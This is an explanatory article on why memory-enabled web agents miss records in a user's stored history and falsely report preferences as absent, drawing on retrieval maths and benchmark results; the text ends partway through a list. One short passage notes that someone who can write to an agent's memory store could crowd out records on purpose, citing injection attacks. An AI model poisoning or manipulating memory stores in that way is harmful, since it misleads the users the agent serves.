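# When an AI agent misses what its user's history contains: failed retrieval, false reports of absence, and how the errors spread

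## How a web agent looks up its user's history

A web agent is a program that uses a large language model to operate websites on a person's behalf. It reads a page, takes an action such as clicking or typing a search, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until the task is complete. Some web agents can also search a memory store, which holds records of what the user has looked up, bought, booked or reviewed. People leave a lot out of their requests, and these records can supply some of it. But a search may fail to return a record that is in the store (a retrieval miss). The agent may then wrongly conclude, or tell the user, that no such record or preference exists (a false absence report).

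In *Large Language Models Empowered Personalized Web Agents*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of agents with access to a user's past. They used the Amazon reviews of 1,000 real users, and their agents called ready-made functions, such as a product search, instead of working through live web pages. In *Persona2Web*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) moved the problem to the open web, with 105 real websites. One of their requests is for doctors "in my usual area that match my preferred provider gender" on the user's preferred website. It leaves out the area (Southside Jacksonville for this user), the doctor's gender (female) and the website (zocdoc.com). No web page can supply those values, so the agent must get them from the user or from the user's history.

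Kim and colleagues wrote every request in three versions. Level 0 spells everything out, level 1 leaves out the website, and level 2 leaves out both the website and the preferences. Personalized agents are meant to handle level 2 requests, such as the doctor request above.

### What the memory store contains

Each record in Persona2Web has a timestamp, a type, an object and a website. The type is web search, web visit, purchase, booking, or review and rating, and the object describes the thing concerned. One record from October 2023, for instance, concerns a small-group, low-activity shore excursion for two adults, booked with Carnival Cruises from Port Canaveral. No field records that the user likes quiet excursions, so a reader has to infer it, preferably from several such records.

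The users are synthetic. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a profile for each of 50 invented people, produced a year of plausible events from the profile, broke the events into actions and turned each action into a record. It cancelled or changed roughly a tenth of them to imitate the untidiness of real life. The histories contain 102,568 records, about 2,051 per user, and only 3.56% of the records contain a preference value word for word. Human judges found these histories more realistic than ones generated without the multi-stage procedure, but both sets are synthetic, and real histories may be messier in ways neither captures. Other benchmarks store data closer to raw browsing. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) keeps the time, web address, page element and action for each step of sessions that an agent carried out on live websites.

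### From request to action

Kim and colleagues added a planner, a retriever and a generator to each of two existing web agents, AgentOccam and Browser-Use, neither of which could consult a user's history. The planner examines the current page and the task to decide whether the next step needs something from the user's past. If it does, the planner writes a history query, a short phrase in ordinary language. The retriever runs the query against the memory store and passes the matching records to the generator, which writes a statement of what they show about the user. The planner then uses that statement to choose its next action.

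In a run that Kim and colleagues reproduce, the user wants sales negotiation courses within their "typical budget and course length limits". The planner first queries the store for the user's preferred website for professional development courses. The retriever returns a set of records, and the generator's output is that the user has turned to coursera.org at least nine times. The agent goes to Coursera and searches for "sales negotiation". The planner then queries the store again for the limits, and the generator's output is that the user has looked for courses under $30 and under 10 hours in total. The agent opens the site's duration filter and applies the limit.

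In this design, the generator writes a statement based on the records the retriever returns, and the planner works from that statement instead of reading through 2,000 records. If the retriever misses relevant records, the planner receives a statement about the user with no indication that those records were left out.

### How the search ranks records

The older way to search text is by keyword. The program counts the words in the query and in each record, gives more weight to rare words, and scores the overlap. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the query "sweet love". The text "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" scores 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" scores 0.078. The text "Nurse!" scores zero because it shares no word with the query.

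Those scores are cosine similarities. Each text becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the record's vector. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps a long text from scoring higher merely because it is long. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

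BM25, the most familiar refinement of keyword search, drops the cosine and adds up a contribution from each word of the query:

log(N / df) × tf / (c(1 − b + b · L / L_avg) + tf)

N is the number of records in the store, df is the number that contain the word, and tf is the number of times the word occurs in the record being scored. L is the length of that record, and L_avg is the average length. The constant c controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls the penalty for length. The logarithm affects the ranking most, because it gives rare words more weight. In a store of 2,051 records, a word that occurs in two of them has nearly ten times the weight of one that occurs in a thousand.

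A keyword search for "physician" misses a record that mentions only a "dermatologist". Embeddings address this problem. An embedding is a vector that a neural language model computes from a text, and training places the vectors of texts with related meanings close together even when the texts share no words. The program compares these vectors with the same cosine formula. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes embedding search as the default in most agent memory systems, though some combine it with keyword search. For example, the agent in *Learning to Remember* (2026) has separate tools for BM25 and embedding search.

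Whatever the scoring method, the program needs a rule for which records to pass on. A top-k cut-off passes on only the k best-matching records; in *Learning to Remember*, each tool returns 20 passages by default. A similarity threshold discards every record that scores below a minimum. Persona2Web applies both. Its retriever uses an embedding model called Stella V5 1.5B and returns up to 20 records that score above 0.5, where 20 records are about 1% of an average user's store. It computes each record's embedding from only the type and object fields, which worked better in a test than also including the timestamp and website. The generator still receives each retrieved record in full.

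Recall is the share of the needed stored records that a search returns. If eight records together show where a user goes to the doctor and the search returns six, recall is 75%, which may still be enough to establish the habit. If a single booking holds the answer, recall for that query is either 100% or zero. Computing recall requires knowing which records were needed. Benchmark designers know this because they planted the preferences, but an agent at work sees only the records its search returned.

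### When the agent looks

Kim and colleagues tested two ways to time the lookup. With on-demand access, the agent consults the store during the task, whenever the planner determines that the next step requires it, as in the Coursera run. With pre-execution access, the agent makes all its history queries before the first action, rewrites the request to include the missing details, and cannot query the history again. According to Hu and colleagues, memory systems in general also differ in when they retrieve, with some doing so once at the start of a task and others at intervals. On-demand access depends on the agent noticing that it lacks information. Hu and colleagues warn of a "silent failure mode" in which an agent overestimates what it already knows and never searches.

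The published example of pre-execution access is worth following closely, because a small false absence report occurs inside a run that ends well. The user asks for books "in my usual work category in my preferred format". The agent makes three queries:

- For the preferred website, the search returns several book purchases, and the generator names Amazon. One of the purchases is *Continuous Discovery Habits* by Teresa Torres.
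- For the usual work-related category, the search returns two records. The generator states that there is no explicit record of work-related book categories, and that the user's interest in product management appears in course searches on Coursera, "not through book purchases".
- For the preferred format, the search returns more purchases, among them *Inspired: How to Create Products Customers Love* by Marty Cagan, and the generator names hardcover.

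Both of those books are about product management. The store held purchases in the category, and the queries before and after returned them, but the query made when the agent needed them apparently did not. The agent could still continue the task because the Coursera records happened to be about the same subject, and it went on to search Amazon for hardcover books on product management.

### What can happen to a stored preference

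The outcome of a lookup depends on whether the store holds evidence of the preference, whether the search returns that evidence, and whether the agent reports the preference as present or absent.

| Evidence in the store? | Search returns it? | Agent's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Present | Correct, though the agent may still fail to apply the preference |
| Yes | Yes | Absent | False absence report; the model overlooked or misread the record |
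| Yes | No | Present | A guess, which may or may not match the record |
| **Yes** | **No** | **Absent** | **Retrieval miss followed by a false absence report** |
| No | No | Absent | Correct about the store, though the user may have a preference that never got into it |
| No | No | Present | Invented preference |

The agent cannot tell the row in bold from the row beneath it by its search results, because the results lack the answer in both cases. A search can return twenty records that resemble the query and still omit the one that contains the answer. In another Persona2Web run, the agent reported that the user had no identifiable baseball team, although several stored records mentioned the Baltimore Orioles.

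### How much depends on the lookup

Without access to the history, no agent in Persona2Web completed a single level 2 request. AgentOccam tended to fill in missing details with arbitrary values, while Browser-Use asked for clarification and stopped. With access, the best success rate was 13%, which Browser-Use reached with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. None of the other three models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-80B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, exceeded 7%. The runs date from December 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all five. Neither on-demand nor pre-execution access was clearly better. On Browser-Use, GPT-4.1 scored 13% with both, while o3 scored 13% with on-demand access and 10% with pre-execution access.

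A second model, GPT-5-mini, reads the whole run, and a task counts as a success only if it gets full marks for the website, the preferences and the task itself. Because this standard is strict, comparing versions of the same request is more informative than the 13%. Averaged over o3, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-80B-Instruct, success was 23.8% when the request spelled everything out, 16.3% when the agent had to work out the website, and 7.8% when it had to work out the preferences too. More than three quarters of the fully specified requests failed, so much of the difficulty is in operating websites and applying stated constraints. Leaving the website and preferences to be inferred from history cut the success rate by two thirds.

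These success rates are also less stable than the other results. When Kim and colleagues repeated the Browser-Use runs in March 2026, GPT-4.1 succeeded on only about 2% of requests, even though its average scores for website, preferences and task completion had all risen. The 13% is therefore best treated as a result from one point in time, since the web keeps changing.

The lookup still matters with later models. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in September 2026 on 480 web tasks that each depend on preferences shown in past sessions. Gemini-3-Pro succeeded on 15.62% of them when it had to rely on retrieval, and GPT-5.4 on 12.71%. When the agents were given the correct preference (the oracle condition), the same models reached 82.92% and 71.04%. With no history, the six models tested succeeded on between 7% and 9%. The retrieval was fairly crude. It matched the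 request against screenshots, kept two past sessions, and used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to work out the preference. A better search might close a good part of the gap.

Results on phone agents give some support to that. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the search step by putting an invented user's entire history of 3,051 events into the text that the model reads. In these tests, from October 2026, Claude Opus 5 got 76.3% of the history-dependent details right. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, got 35% of such details right with no history and 63% with the 50 events that an embedding search ranked highest. Adding the other 3,001 events brought no further gain.

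## Why a search misses a record that is stored

Kim and colleagues sorted the personalization errors that AgentOccam made with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and retrieval failures were the most common type, at nearly half. A record can be lost at several points between the planner's query and the text the generator reads. The query may be too vague or worded differently from the record. The record's embedding may represent its contents poorly. The record may score below the similarity threshold, or it may pass the threshold but rank too low for the top-k cut-off, sometimes because near-copies of other records rank above it.

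### A query that is too broad

In one Persona2Web run, the user wants shore excursions for a cruise that match "my usual preferences and budget". The planner queries the store for the "user's usual shore excursion preferences", and the generator reports that the histories contain no direct information about them. The planner's next query, about the cruise itinerary, retrieves a booking for a small-group, low-activity excursion from Port Canaveral, which would have helped answer the earlier query. Kim and colleagues say the earlier query missed the booking because it was too broad. Once the planner lists the attributes it needs ("activity type, activity level, price range"), the generator reports a preference for spending $30 to $70 per person.

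Words such as "usual" and "preferences" describe a pattern across many records, but each record describes one event, so these words change the query's vector without bringing it much closer to any particular booking. A single record can, however, contain an activity level or a price.

The extra detail did not help reliably, though. The planner soon repeated the query with only the word "and" added, and the generator's output was about family-friendly activities in East Nashville. The published log for this run includes the generator's statements but not all the records behind them, so either the search or the generator could have caused the change, and the same is true of the original miss.

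### A query worded unlike the record

In the run where the agent failed to identify the user's baseball team, the planner's query was "What is the user's favorite or preferred MLB team?" No record that mentions the Baltimore Orioles explicitly calls them the user's favorite team, and Kim and colleagues blame the failure on that gap. The same run included an almost identical query about football, which produced the Baltimore Ravens. Unless the football records were more explicit, the missing word "favorite" probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

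Differences in wording between a query and a stored record hurt keyword search most, but they also hurt embedding search a good deal. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, measured this with LIMIT, a dataset whose texts list things that invented people like and whose queries take the form "who likes X?" In a version with 46 texts, they replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of BM25, a keyword method, fell by more than 89%, and that of a Qwen3 embedding model fell by 38.9%.

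### An index key that blurs the record

A record's index key is the text from which the program computes the record's embedding. Persona2Web's key contains the record's type and object. Kim and colleagues compared it with a longer key that also included the timestamp and website, using Qwen3-80B-Instruct as the agent's model. The longer key lowered the preference score from 0.677 to 0.480 with on-demand access, and from 0.737 to 0.703 with pre-execution access. They attribute the drop to noise from the added fields, because an embedding search cannot make much use of a date and the extra text obscures what the record is about.

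The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Half of the preference score is for retrieving a preference and half is for applying it, so it is not a measure of recall. The same model with the same short key also scored lower in the main on-demand experiment, at 0.551 on Browser-Use and 0.480 on AgentOccam, so differences between experiments were about as large as the effect of the key.

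The short key also prevents the search from matching a query about purchases from a particular shop or in a particular month unless the object field happens to mention the shop or the date. This test does not isolate that effect.

A search can also miss a detail in a long text because a single vector has to represent the whole text. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) warns that a high score may reflect general relatedness but not a local detail. For example, the vector for a long description of a weekend trip may contain almost no information about the one phrase that mentions an aisle seat.

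*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, May 2026) found signs of this in tests of four memory systems. One test stores two to five preferences of the same kind in separate conversations, such as a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat. The system must then answer a question that needs all of them, such as which hats to pack for a trip with mixed weather. Systems that stored longer memories tended to do worse on this test, and Garg and colleagues attribute the drop to large memories that "pollute" the embeddings.

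### A score below the similarity threshold

Persona2Web's score threshold of 0.5 probably explains the small false report of absence in the run about work-related books. The log lists only two records for the query about the book category, although the cut-off allowed up to 20. If that list is complete, the purchases of product management books scored 0.5 or less for this query, and a higher cut-off would not have retrieved them.

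Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, explain why a threshold can be fragile. Suppose every relevant record scores just above the threshold τ and every irrelevant one just below it. The search is then perfect, but a slight change to a text can push its score across the line. They therefore look for embeddings with a margin m:

- relevant records score at least τ + m
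- irrelevant records score at most τ − m

When m is small, a record can score 0.51 for one phrasing of a query and 0.49 for another. If the retrieval cutoff lies between those scores, the generator receives the full record for the first phrasing and none of it for the second.

Lowering the threshold would let in more weak matches, some useful and some not, and the cut-off would then determine which of them the search returns. Kim and colleagues report results for only one threshold and one cut-off, so their experiments cannot show how many misses are due to the threshold and how many to the cut-off.

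### A rank below the top-k cut-off

If m records are relevant to a task and the search returns at most k, recall cannot exceed k/m. This limit matters a great deal when the answer depends on all m records, but hardly at all when a few of many similar records are enough, as when identifying a user's favorite website for courses.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simulated conversations that cover a week, a month or a quarter of a user's life. In the quarterly version, answering a question takes information from 28.4 earlier sessions on average and from as many as 309. If each session were one record, a search that returned only 20 records could find at most 71% of those needed for a question that draws on 28 sessions, and 6.5% for one that draws on 309, even with perfect ranking.

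Raising k, the number of memories a search returns, helped systems find more of the coexisting preferences in the MemFail tests. The gains were small where the stored memories had already lost the necessary detail. When a question was about a person the store did not describe, a larger k brought in descriptions of other people, and the model sometimes answered from those.

### Crowding by near-duplicates

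The cut-off limits how many records are returned, even when many of them repeat the same information. Suppose a user ran 25 nearly identical searches for flights to Denver and once booked an aisle seat. A query about flight preferences may rank all 25 searches above the booking, so a cut-off of 20 would return only those searches and leave out the booking.

Browsing histories contain a lot of this repetition. When Kim and colleagues generated their histories, they broke each complex event into three to eight actions, such as a search, a visit to a review page, a booking and a review. Three eight-action events on one subject are enough to fill all 20 places. The user in the book-buying run had also bought the same hardcover, *Inspired*, in February and May 2024.

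Indirect evidence suggests that a search is more likely to miss a record when many similar texts are stored. On the version of LIMIT with 46 texts, the best embedding models had a recall of just under 60% when they returned two texts per query. Weller and colleagues ran the same queries against 50,000 texts, nearly all irrelevant lists of other people's likes, and the models struggled to reach 20% recall even when they returned 100 texts. The added texts shared a form and general subject, as many records in a browsing history do, though they were not near-duplicates of one another.

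Someone who can write to the store could crowd out a record on purpose. Garg and colleagues cite two published attacks that inject content into the memory of language-model agents, InjecMEM (2025) and ER-MIA (2026). They do not describe either as an attempt to hide existing records, so the attacks are only indirect evidence of this risk.

### What an embedding can represent

Some misses might be unavoidable because of the geometry of embeddings. For example, four records could be points A, B, C and D, in that order around a circle. A query is a direction from the center, and the search returns the two nearest points. Some queries return A and B, and others return B and C. No query can return A and C, because B or D is always nearer than one of them. With more dimensions, a search can return more combinations.

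Weller and colleagues turned this into a general bound. Take n records and suppose that, for every possible set of k records, some query ranks exactly that set on top. Suppose also that each record in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every record outside it. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from n. The proof compares volumes. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

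For a store the size of Persona2Web's, with 2,051 records, a cut-off of 20 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 46 dimensions. Weller and colleagues give about 4,096 dimensions for the largest research embeddings and fewer than 1,000 for most embeddings in web-scale search. The bound is a minimum, and the real requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues fitted vectors directly to the correct answers for 100 texts, with two results per query, they needed more than 18 dimensions, compared with a bound of 4. Even so, several times 46 dimensions would fit in an ordinary embedding. The bound becomes a serious constraint for much larger collections and longer result lists, but it is unlikely to explain why an agent misses a record among 2,000.

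Later work supports that reading. Bangachev and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of texts. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested real embeddings on 20 datasets. They kept the stored vectors fixed and calculated a vector for each query that would retrieve as many of the correct texts as possible. Recall with these ideal query vectors was above 95% on nearly all the datasets. When embedding models computed the query vectors from the query's words, recall rarely exceeded 50% and was often below 25%.

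The 95% is an upper limit that no working system is likely to reach, because Wikum and colleagues used the correct answers to find the ideal query vectors. But it shows that the stored vectors were seldom the problem. A query vector that would find the missing record usually exists, but the embedding model does not produce it from the query it receives. Training on similar queries gave limited help. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions, Qwen3-Embedding-4B reached an average recall of 0.982 on the queries used in training and 0.245 on new ones.

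A search can also miss a stored record because its embeddings have too few dimensions. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 manually analyzed retrieval failures to this cause. Its tests, aimed at product search, used vectors cut to between 8 and 384 dimensions. Results for the easiest queries stopped improving at 32 dimensions, while the hardest queries needed 256. If a developer shortens embeddings to save storage, the difficult queries may therefore fail first.

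A search system can instead keep several vectors for each text, typically one for each word or part of a word, and match the parts of the query against them separately. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that some search tasks require exponentially large single vectors but only moderately sized sets of vectors. After training on LIMIT, a multi-vector model tested by Wikum and colleagues had a recall of 0.998 on new queries, compared with 0.068 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

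When the collection is small, a model can also read all of it instead of searching. Weller and colleagues put all 46 texts and 1,000 queries into a single prompt for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and it answered every query correctly.

### How much the search method matters

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, compared search methods directly in March 2026. They used LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations between two people, with 1,540 questions about what was said. They stored the conversations in three ways:

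- as raw chunks of three turns
- as facts that a language model extracted
- as a summary of each session

They then searched each store by embedding, by BM25, and by a combination in which GPT-5.2 reranked the best candidates from both. Every search returned five entries, and GPT-5-mini wrote the answers. The table shows the accuracy for each store and search method, with retrieval failures as a share of all questions in parentheses.

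| Stored as | Embedding search | BM25 | Both, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9% (15.8%) | 59.2% (35.3%) | 81.1% (11.4%) |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% (21.2%) | 49.4% (46.3%) | 77.3% (15.1%) |
| Session summaries | 70.1% (20.4%) | 62.7% (29.8%) | 73.3% (18.2%) |
| **Average accuracy** | **73.4%** | **57.1%** | **77.2%** |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters more than the storage method. Most of the 20-point spread in average accuracy comes from BM25 performing poorly on its own. The combined method scored 3.8 points higher than plain embedding search. The researchers put the effect of the storage method at 3 to 8 points, but their BM25 results range over 13 points, from 49.4% with extracted facts to 62.7% with summaries. The storage method therefore seems to matter more when the search is poor.

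Yuan and colleagues count retrieval failures on 11% to 46% of questions, but some of these are write failures, in which the stored entries lack the necessary detail. Raw chunks give the cleanest estimate, 11.4% to 35.3%, because the program stores the conversation unchanged.

The study tested one answering model on one benchmark at one cut-off, and language models judged the answers and classified the failures. Its rates may not carry over to web agents that search a browsing history, because people often state what they like in conversation, whereas an agent has to infer it from a purchase record.

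### When the search finds only some of the records

Many misses are partial, and these can be harder to notice because the results look relevant. In an April 2026 paper, Uddin and colleagues examined 75 wrong answers by hand, 25 for each of three kinds of task. The wrong answers came from the best-performing memory agent for each task, and every agent used GPT-4o-mini to write its answers.

| Task | Errors involving partial retrieval |
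|---|---|
| Recommending something | 7 of 25 |
| Remembering stored information | 18 of 25 |
| Reasoning over several memories | 25 of 25 |

In one of the remembering errors, the user asked for a project summary, and the agent included the objectives and deadlines from the first conversation but left out the collaborators and risk assessment that the user had added later. Among the recommendation errors, 16 of 25 came instead from outdated preferences. Some agents extract or rewrite information before they store it, so a few apparent retrieval errors may have begun as write failures.

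Missed records affect some tasks more than others, largely because some answers need every relevant record. A recommendation can be reasonable with half the evidence, but to calculate what remains of a monthly budget, an agent needs every expense. If it finds each of ten expenses with a probability of 90%, and the misses are independent, it finds all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10).

A search can also return a memory of a behavior without the condition attached to it. In an example from MemFail, Amara sends postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown, and the model had to answer whether she would send one from a distant coastal resort. The search returned a memory that Amara writes such postcards "only during certain visits to places" and another about her postcard collection, but not the memory that named the hometown. The model answered "Maybe" when the correct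 answer was no. The memory system had contributed to this miss by rewriting one clear sentence as several vaguer ones.

Sometimes a needed record has little in common with the question. Another MemFail example stores three facts: Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt Carlos to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes Carlos post cheerful photos. The question is what Carlos ends up doing on the kind of afternoons he adores. The search returned the fact about rainy afternoons and an irrelevant one about another person's scarves. It missed the fact about the photos, which is connected to the question only through the banana bread.

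### When any one of several records would do

Preferences have an advantage here, because a habit usually leaves more than one record. Suppose any one of n records would reveal a preference and a search finds each of them with probability r. If the misses are independent, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a search has a probability r = 0.5 of finding each record, independently of the others, and five records state the same preference, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Even a mediocre search would therefore rarely miss a well-documented preference.

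Misses are often correlated because the records tend to resemble one another. If none of the records about the Orioles contains the word "favorite", a query that depends on that word can miss them all. Suppose half of all queries suit the records and find each one with probability 0.9, while the other half find each one with probability 0.1. The average probability of finding a given record is then 0.5. In the extreme case, half of the queries find every record and the rest find none.

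| Records that would each suffice | Independent misses | Query wording matters | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 70.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.6% | 50% |

With ten records, the chance of missing all of them is about one in a thousand if the misses are independent, one in six if the wording matters, and one in two in the extreme case. A long history of a habit therefore protects against a miss less than the number of records suggests. Repeating the query word for word does not help either, because Persona2Web's retriever compares the query with every record and returns the same results each time. Another attempt has a real chance of success only if the search changes, for example through a reworded query.

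## Failures that look like a missed record: never stored, or found and not used

In one PersonaTrail task, the user asked for a nearby concert by "an artist I usually follow". The user's past sessions pointed to The Weeknd, but the agent ended up on a page for a concert by Lee Seung Yoon. A retrieval miss could produce that result. So could a write failure, where the program that turned browsing sessions into records left out the artist's name, or a use failure, where the search returned the name but the agent didn't apply it. Yang and colleagues found that the agent had received a record describing the user's repeated searches for concerts by The Weeknd, so this was a use failure.

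Each cause needs a different repair. After a write failure, no query can recover the missing detail, so a developer has to change what the program stores and rebuild the store from the original logs, if they still exist. To fix a retrieval miss, the developer has to change the search, for example by rewording the query or raising the cut-off. To fix a use failure, the developer has to improve how the agent reads the record or operates the website. Someone who mistakes a use failure for a retrieval miss may raise the cut-off, which gives the agent more text to read but doesn't fix the failure.

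### Preferences that never reach the store

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues tested two existing memory methods on PersonaTrail. AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) turns past sessions into reusable workflows, and ReasoningBank turns them into general lessons about what worked and what did not. Their designers wanted agents to get better at operating websites, not to remember one person's tastes, so Yang and colleagues gave each user a separate store and tagged every entry with its time and web address.

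One user asked for an article "in my area of interest". In four past sessions, the user had chosen the category "Moloco Ads" on a company blog. AWM stored the steps for finding the blog and clicking a category filter, but left an empty slot for the category's name. ReasoningBank's lessons referred to "specific product lines" and "the correct article". The search returned the right ReasoningBank entries, but the agent could not learn from them which category the user preferred. ReasoningBank's omission is harder to spot than AWM's empty slot because its sentences look complete.

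Yang and colleagues present these as representative cases and do not count how often the preference disappeared. Some entries must have kept something useful, perhaps in their web addresses, because Qwen3.6-27B with ReasoningBank completed 46.5% of the single-website tasks that depended on a preference, compared with 2% when it had no history.

Their own method, PACMem (Preference-Aware Contextual Memory), stores facts and preferences separately. A language model first divides the raw log wherever the user turns to a different activity. The program merges neighboring pieces whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75, and the model decides whether to merge the rest. For each episode, the model writes a factual record with a title, times, page addresses and actions. The program links any two factual records with a similarity above 0.5, and linked records form a cluster. For each cluster,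 the model writes a preference record describing the habit behind it, such as a favorite website or genre.

When a request arrives, the program picks six factual records and six preference records as candidates, plus any factual records that match a date in the request. A model scores the candidates from 0 to 10 and discards those below 5. The agent receives at most three factual records and four preference records.

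The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed with each kind of memory. In the "past page" tasks, the user asks the agent to return to a page from an earlier session.

| Memory | Preference, one website | Preference, several websites | Past page, one website | Past page, several websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| AWM | 28.0% | 1.7% | 9.4% | 17.8% |
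| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 13.7% | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding search of the raw log | 46.4% | 10.3% | 20.8% | 7.4% |
| PACMem | 53.6% | 25.4% | 64.8% | 39.0% |
| Correct raw sessions (oracle condition) | 84.5% | 27.1% | 61.3% | 15.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the oracle condition that the main problem is how a system represents the history, not how it searches it. The results for past pages support this, since the agent did better with PACMem than with the correct raw sessions, by a wide margin when the task covered several websites. The results for preferences on one website don't support it, because giving the agent the correct raw sessions removed about two thirds of the failures that remained with PACMem. PACMem must therefore often have failed to record or return something the agent needed.

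The factual records also helped with preference tasks. When Yang and colleagues removed the preference records, Qwen's success on all preference tasks fell from 42.5% to 37.3%. When they removed the factual records instead, it fell to 36.0%, and success on past-page tasks fell from 54.7% to 32.6%. PACMem also did better than pre-execution access on Persona2Web, where Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on 16.2% of requests with PACMem and 10.8% without it.

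A developer can also guard against write failures by keeping the original text. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps every conversation and extracts short facts from it. The system matches a request against the facts, and each fact points to the messages it came from. If a fact leaves out a detail, the agent can still read it in the original messages.

Leto can still miss a stored message, because its search cannot easily reach one that no extracted fact points to. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, plain search over the raw text got some simple questions right that Leto got wrong. In about 40% of those cases, no extracted fact pointed to a message that held the evidence. These failures look like retrieval misses because the message is in the store, but the fix belongs in the step that writes the facts.

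### Preferences that the agent has but does not apply

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, gave 16 systems two tests for each of 1,000 preferences held by invented users. The recall test asked about the preference directly, for example whether the user had any seasonal allergies. The action test set a task that didn't mention the preference but where it should matter, such as suggesting a place and packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 judged whether the response to this task took better account of the preference than the same model's response without any memory.

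The best system in these July 2026 tests, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its prompt, acted on about two thirds of the preferences it had recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash acted on 57% and GPT-4o-mini on 16.3%. These are averages over three ways of revealing a preference. When users stated their preferences outright, Gemini recalled 99.5% of them and acted on 72% of those. Across the tests, systems were least likely to act on health preferences, followed by therapy and emotional preferences.

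A memory system can reduce use failures as well as retrieval misses. GPT-4o-mini acted on 54.6% of the preferences it recalled when using Mem0, an open-source system that extracts short facts from conversations, instead of reading the whole history. The preference was in its prompt, or at least searchable, in both cases, but a small model seems to apply a short list of facts more easily than a long transcript.

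Results from PrefEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows a preference stated earlier in a conversation, support the same conclusion. Chen and Paracha, of the cloud company DigitalOcean, compared Leto with six other memory systems in November 2026. They counted a preference as present if at least 40% of its main words appeared in the text the agent received.

| Memory | Preference present | Followed when present | Followed overall |
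|---|---|---|---|
| Leto | 84% | 64% | 60.5% |
| Six other memory systems | 12% to 69% | 32% to 56% | 9.4% to 44.2% |
| Whole history in the prompt (GPT-4o-mini) | 100% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The word count understates how often Leto supplied the preference. If the agent followed 64% of the preferences in the 84% of cases where the count found them, those cases contribute about 54 points of the 60.5% total. To reach that total, the agent must also have followed about 42% of the preferences that the count missed. An agent with no memory followed only 1.4%, so Leto must often have supplied those preferences in different words.

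Web agents also have to operate a site, which adds difficulty. Shin and colleagues' September 2026 tests on AdaptArena included an oracle condition, in which agents received only the relevant preferences. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, still failed about one task in six, and the weakest, Qwen-3-VL-32B, failed nearly six in ten. When agents received all twelve of a user's preferences and had to select the relevant ones, success rates were 15 to 21 percentage points lower than in the oracle condition.

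Shin and colleagues also looked at runs in which an agent had to infer the user's preference from past sessions and a judge model found its behavior consistent with the correct preference. In these runs, Gemini-3-Pro completed 47.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 40.0%. The unsuccessful agents clicked on elements without effect, looped, or failed to stop once they had the answer. But Gemini-3-Pro did far better on the same websites when told the preference, so trouble with the websites probably does not account for the whole shortfall. An agent can also infer a preference that is right in general but too vague to act on.

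The Persona2Web runs contain simpler examples. An agent retrieved the user's location, Los Angeles, but did not set it before searching, so the results were for the wrong place. Another agent, shopping for an external drive, applied the user's capacity and port requirements but not the $120 budget. Kim and colleagues also gave agents a written profile stating the user's preferences. With pre-execution access on Browser-Use, this raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 13% to only 27%.

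### Whether search or use fails more often

Published error counts disagree about which stage causes more errors. In Kim and colleagues' count for Gemini-2.5-Flash, retrieval failures made up nearly half of the personalization errors. Failures to use retrieved information came second, and repeated, overly broad queries came third. Less often, the agent invented a preference, such as a minimum rating of four stars.

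Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2ActBench*, also found that retrieval misses were the largest class. Their 400 tasks ask an agent to fill in the settings of a software tool, such as a flight search, from details scattered across past conversations. They sorted the failures into five types, namely retrieval misses and these four:

- **Retrieved but unused:** the search returned the evidence, and the agent did not apply it.
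- **Hallucinated default:** the agent invented a value where it should have kept the tool's default.
- **Lossless retention failure:** the agent cut short or garbled a long value, such as a web address.
- **Tool selection error:** the agent picked the wrong tool.

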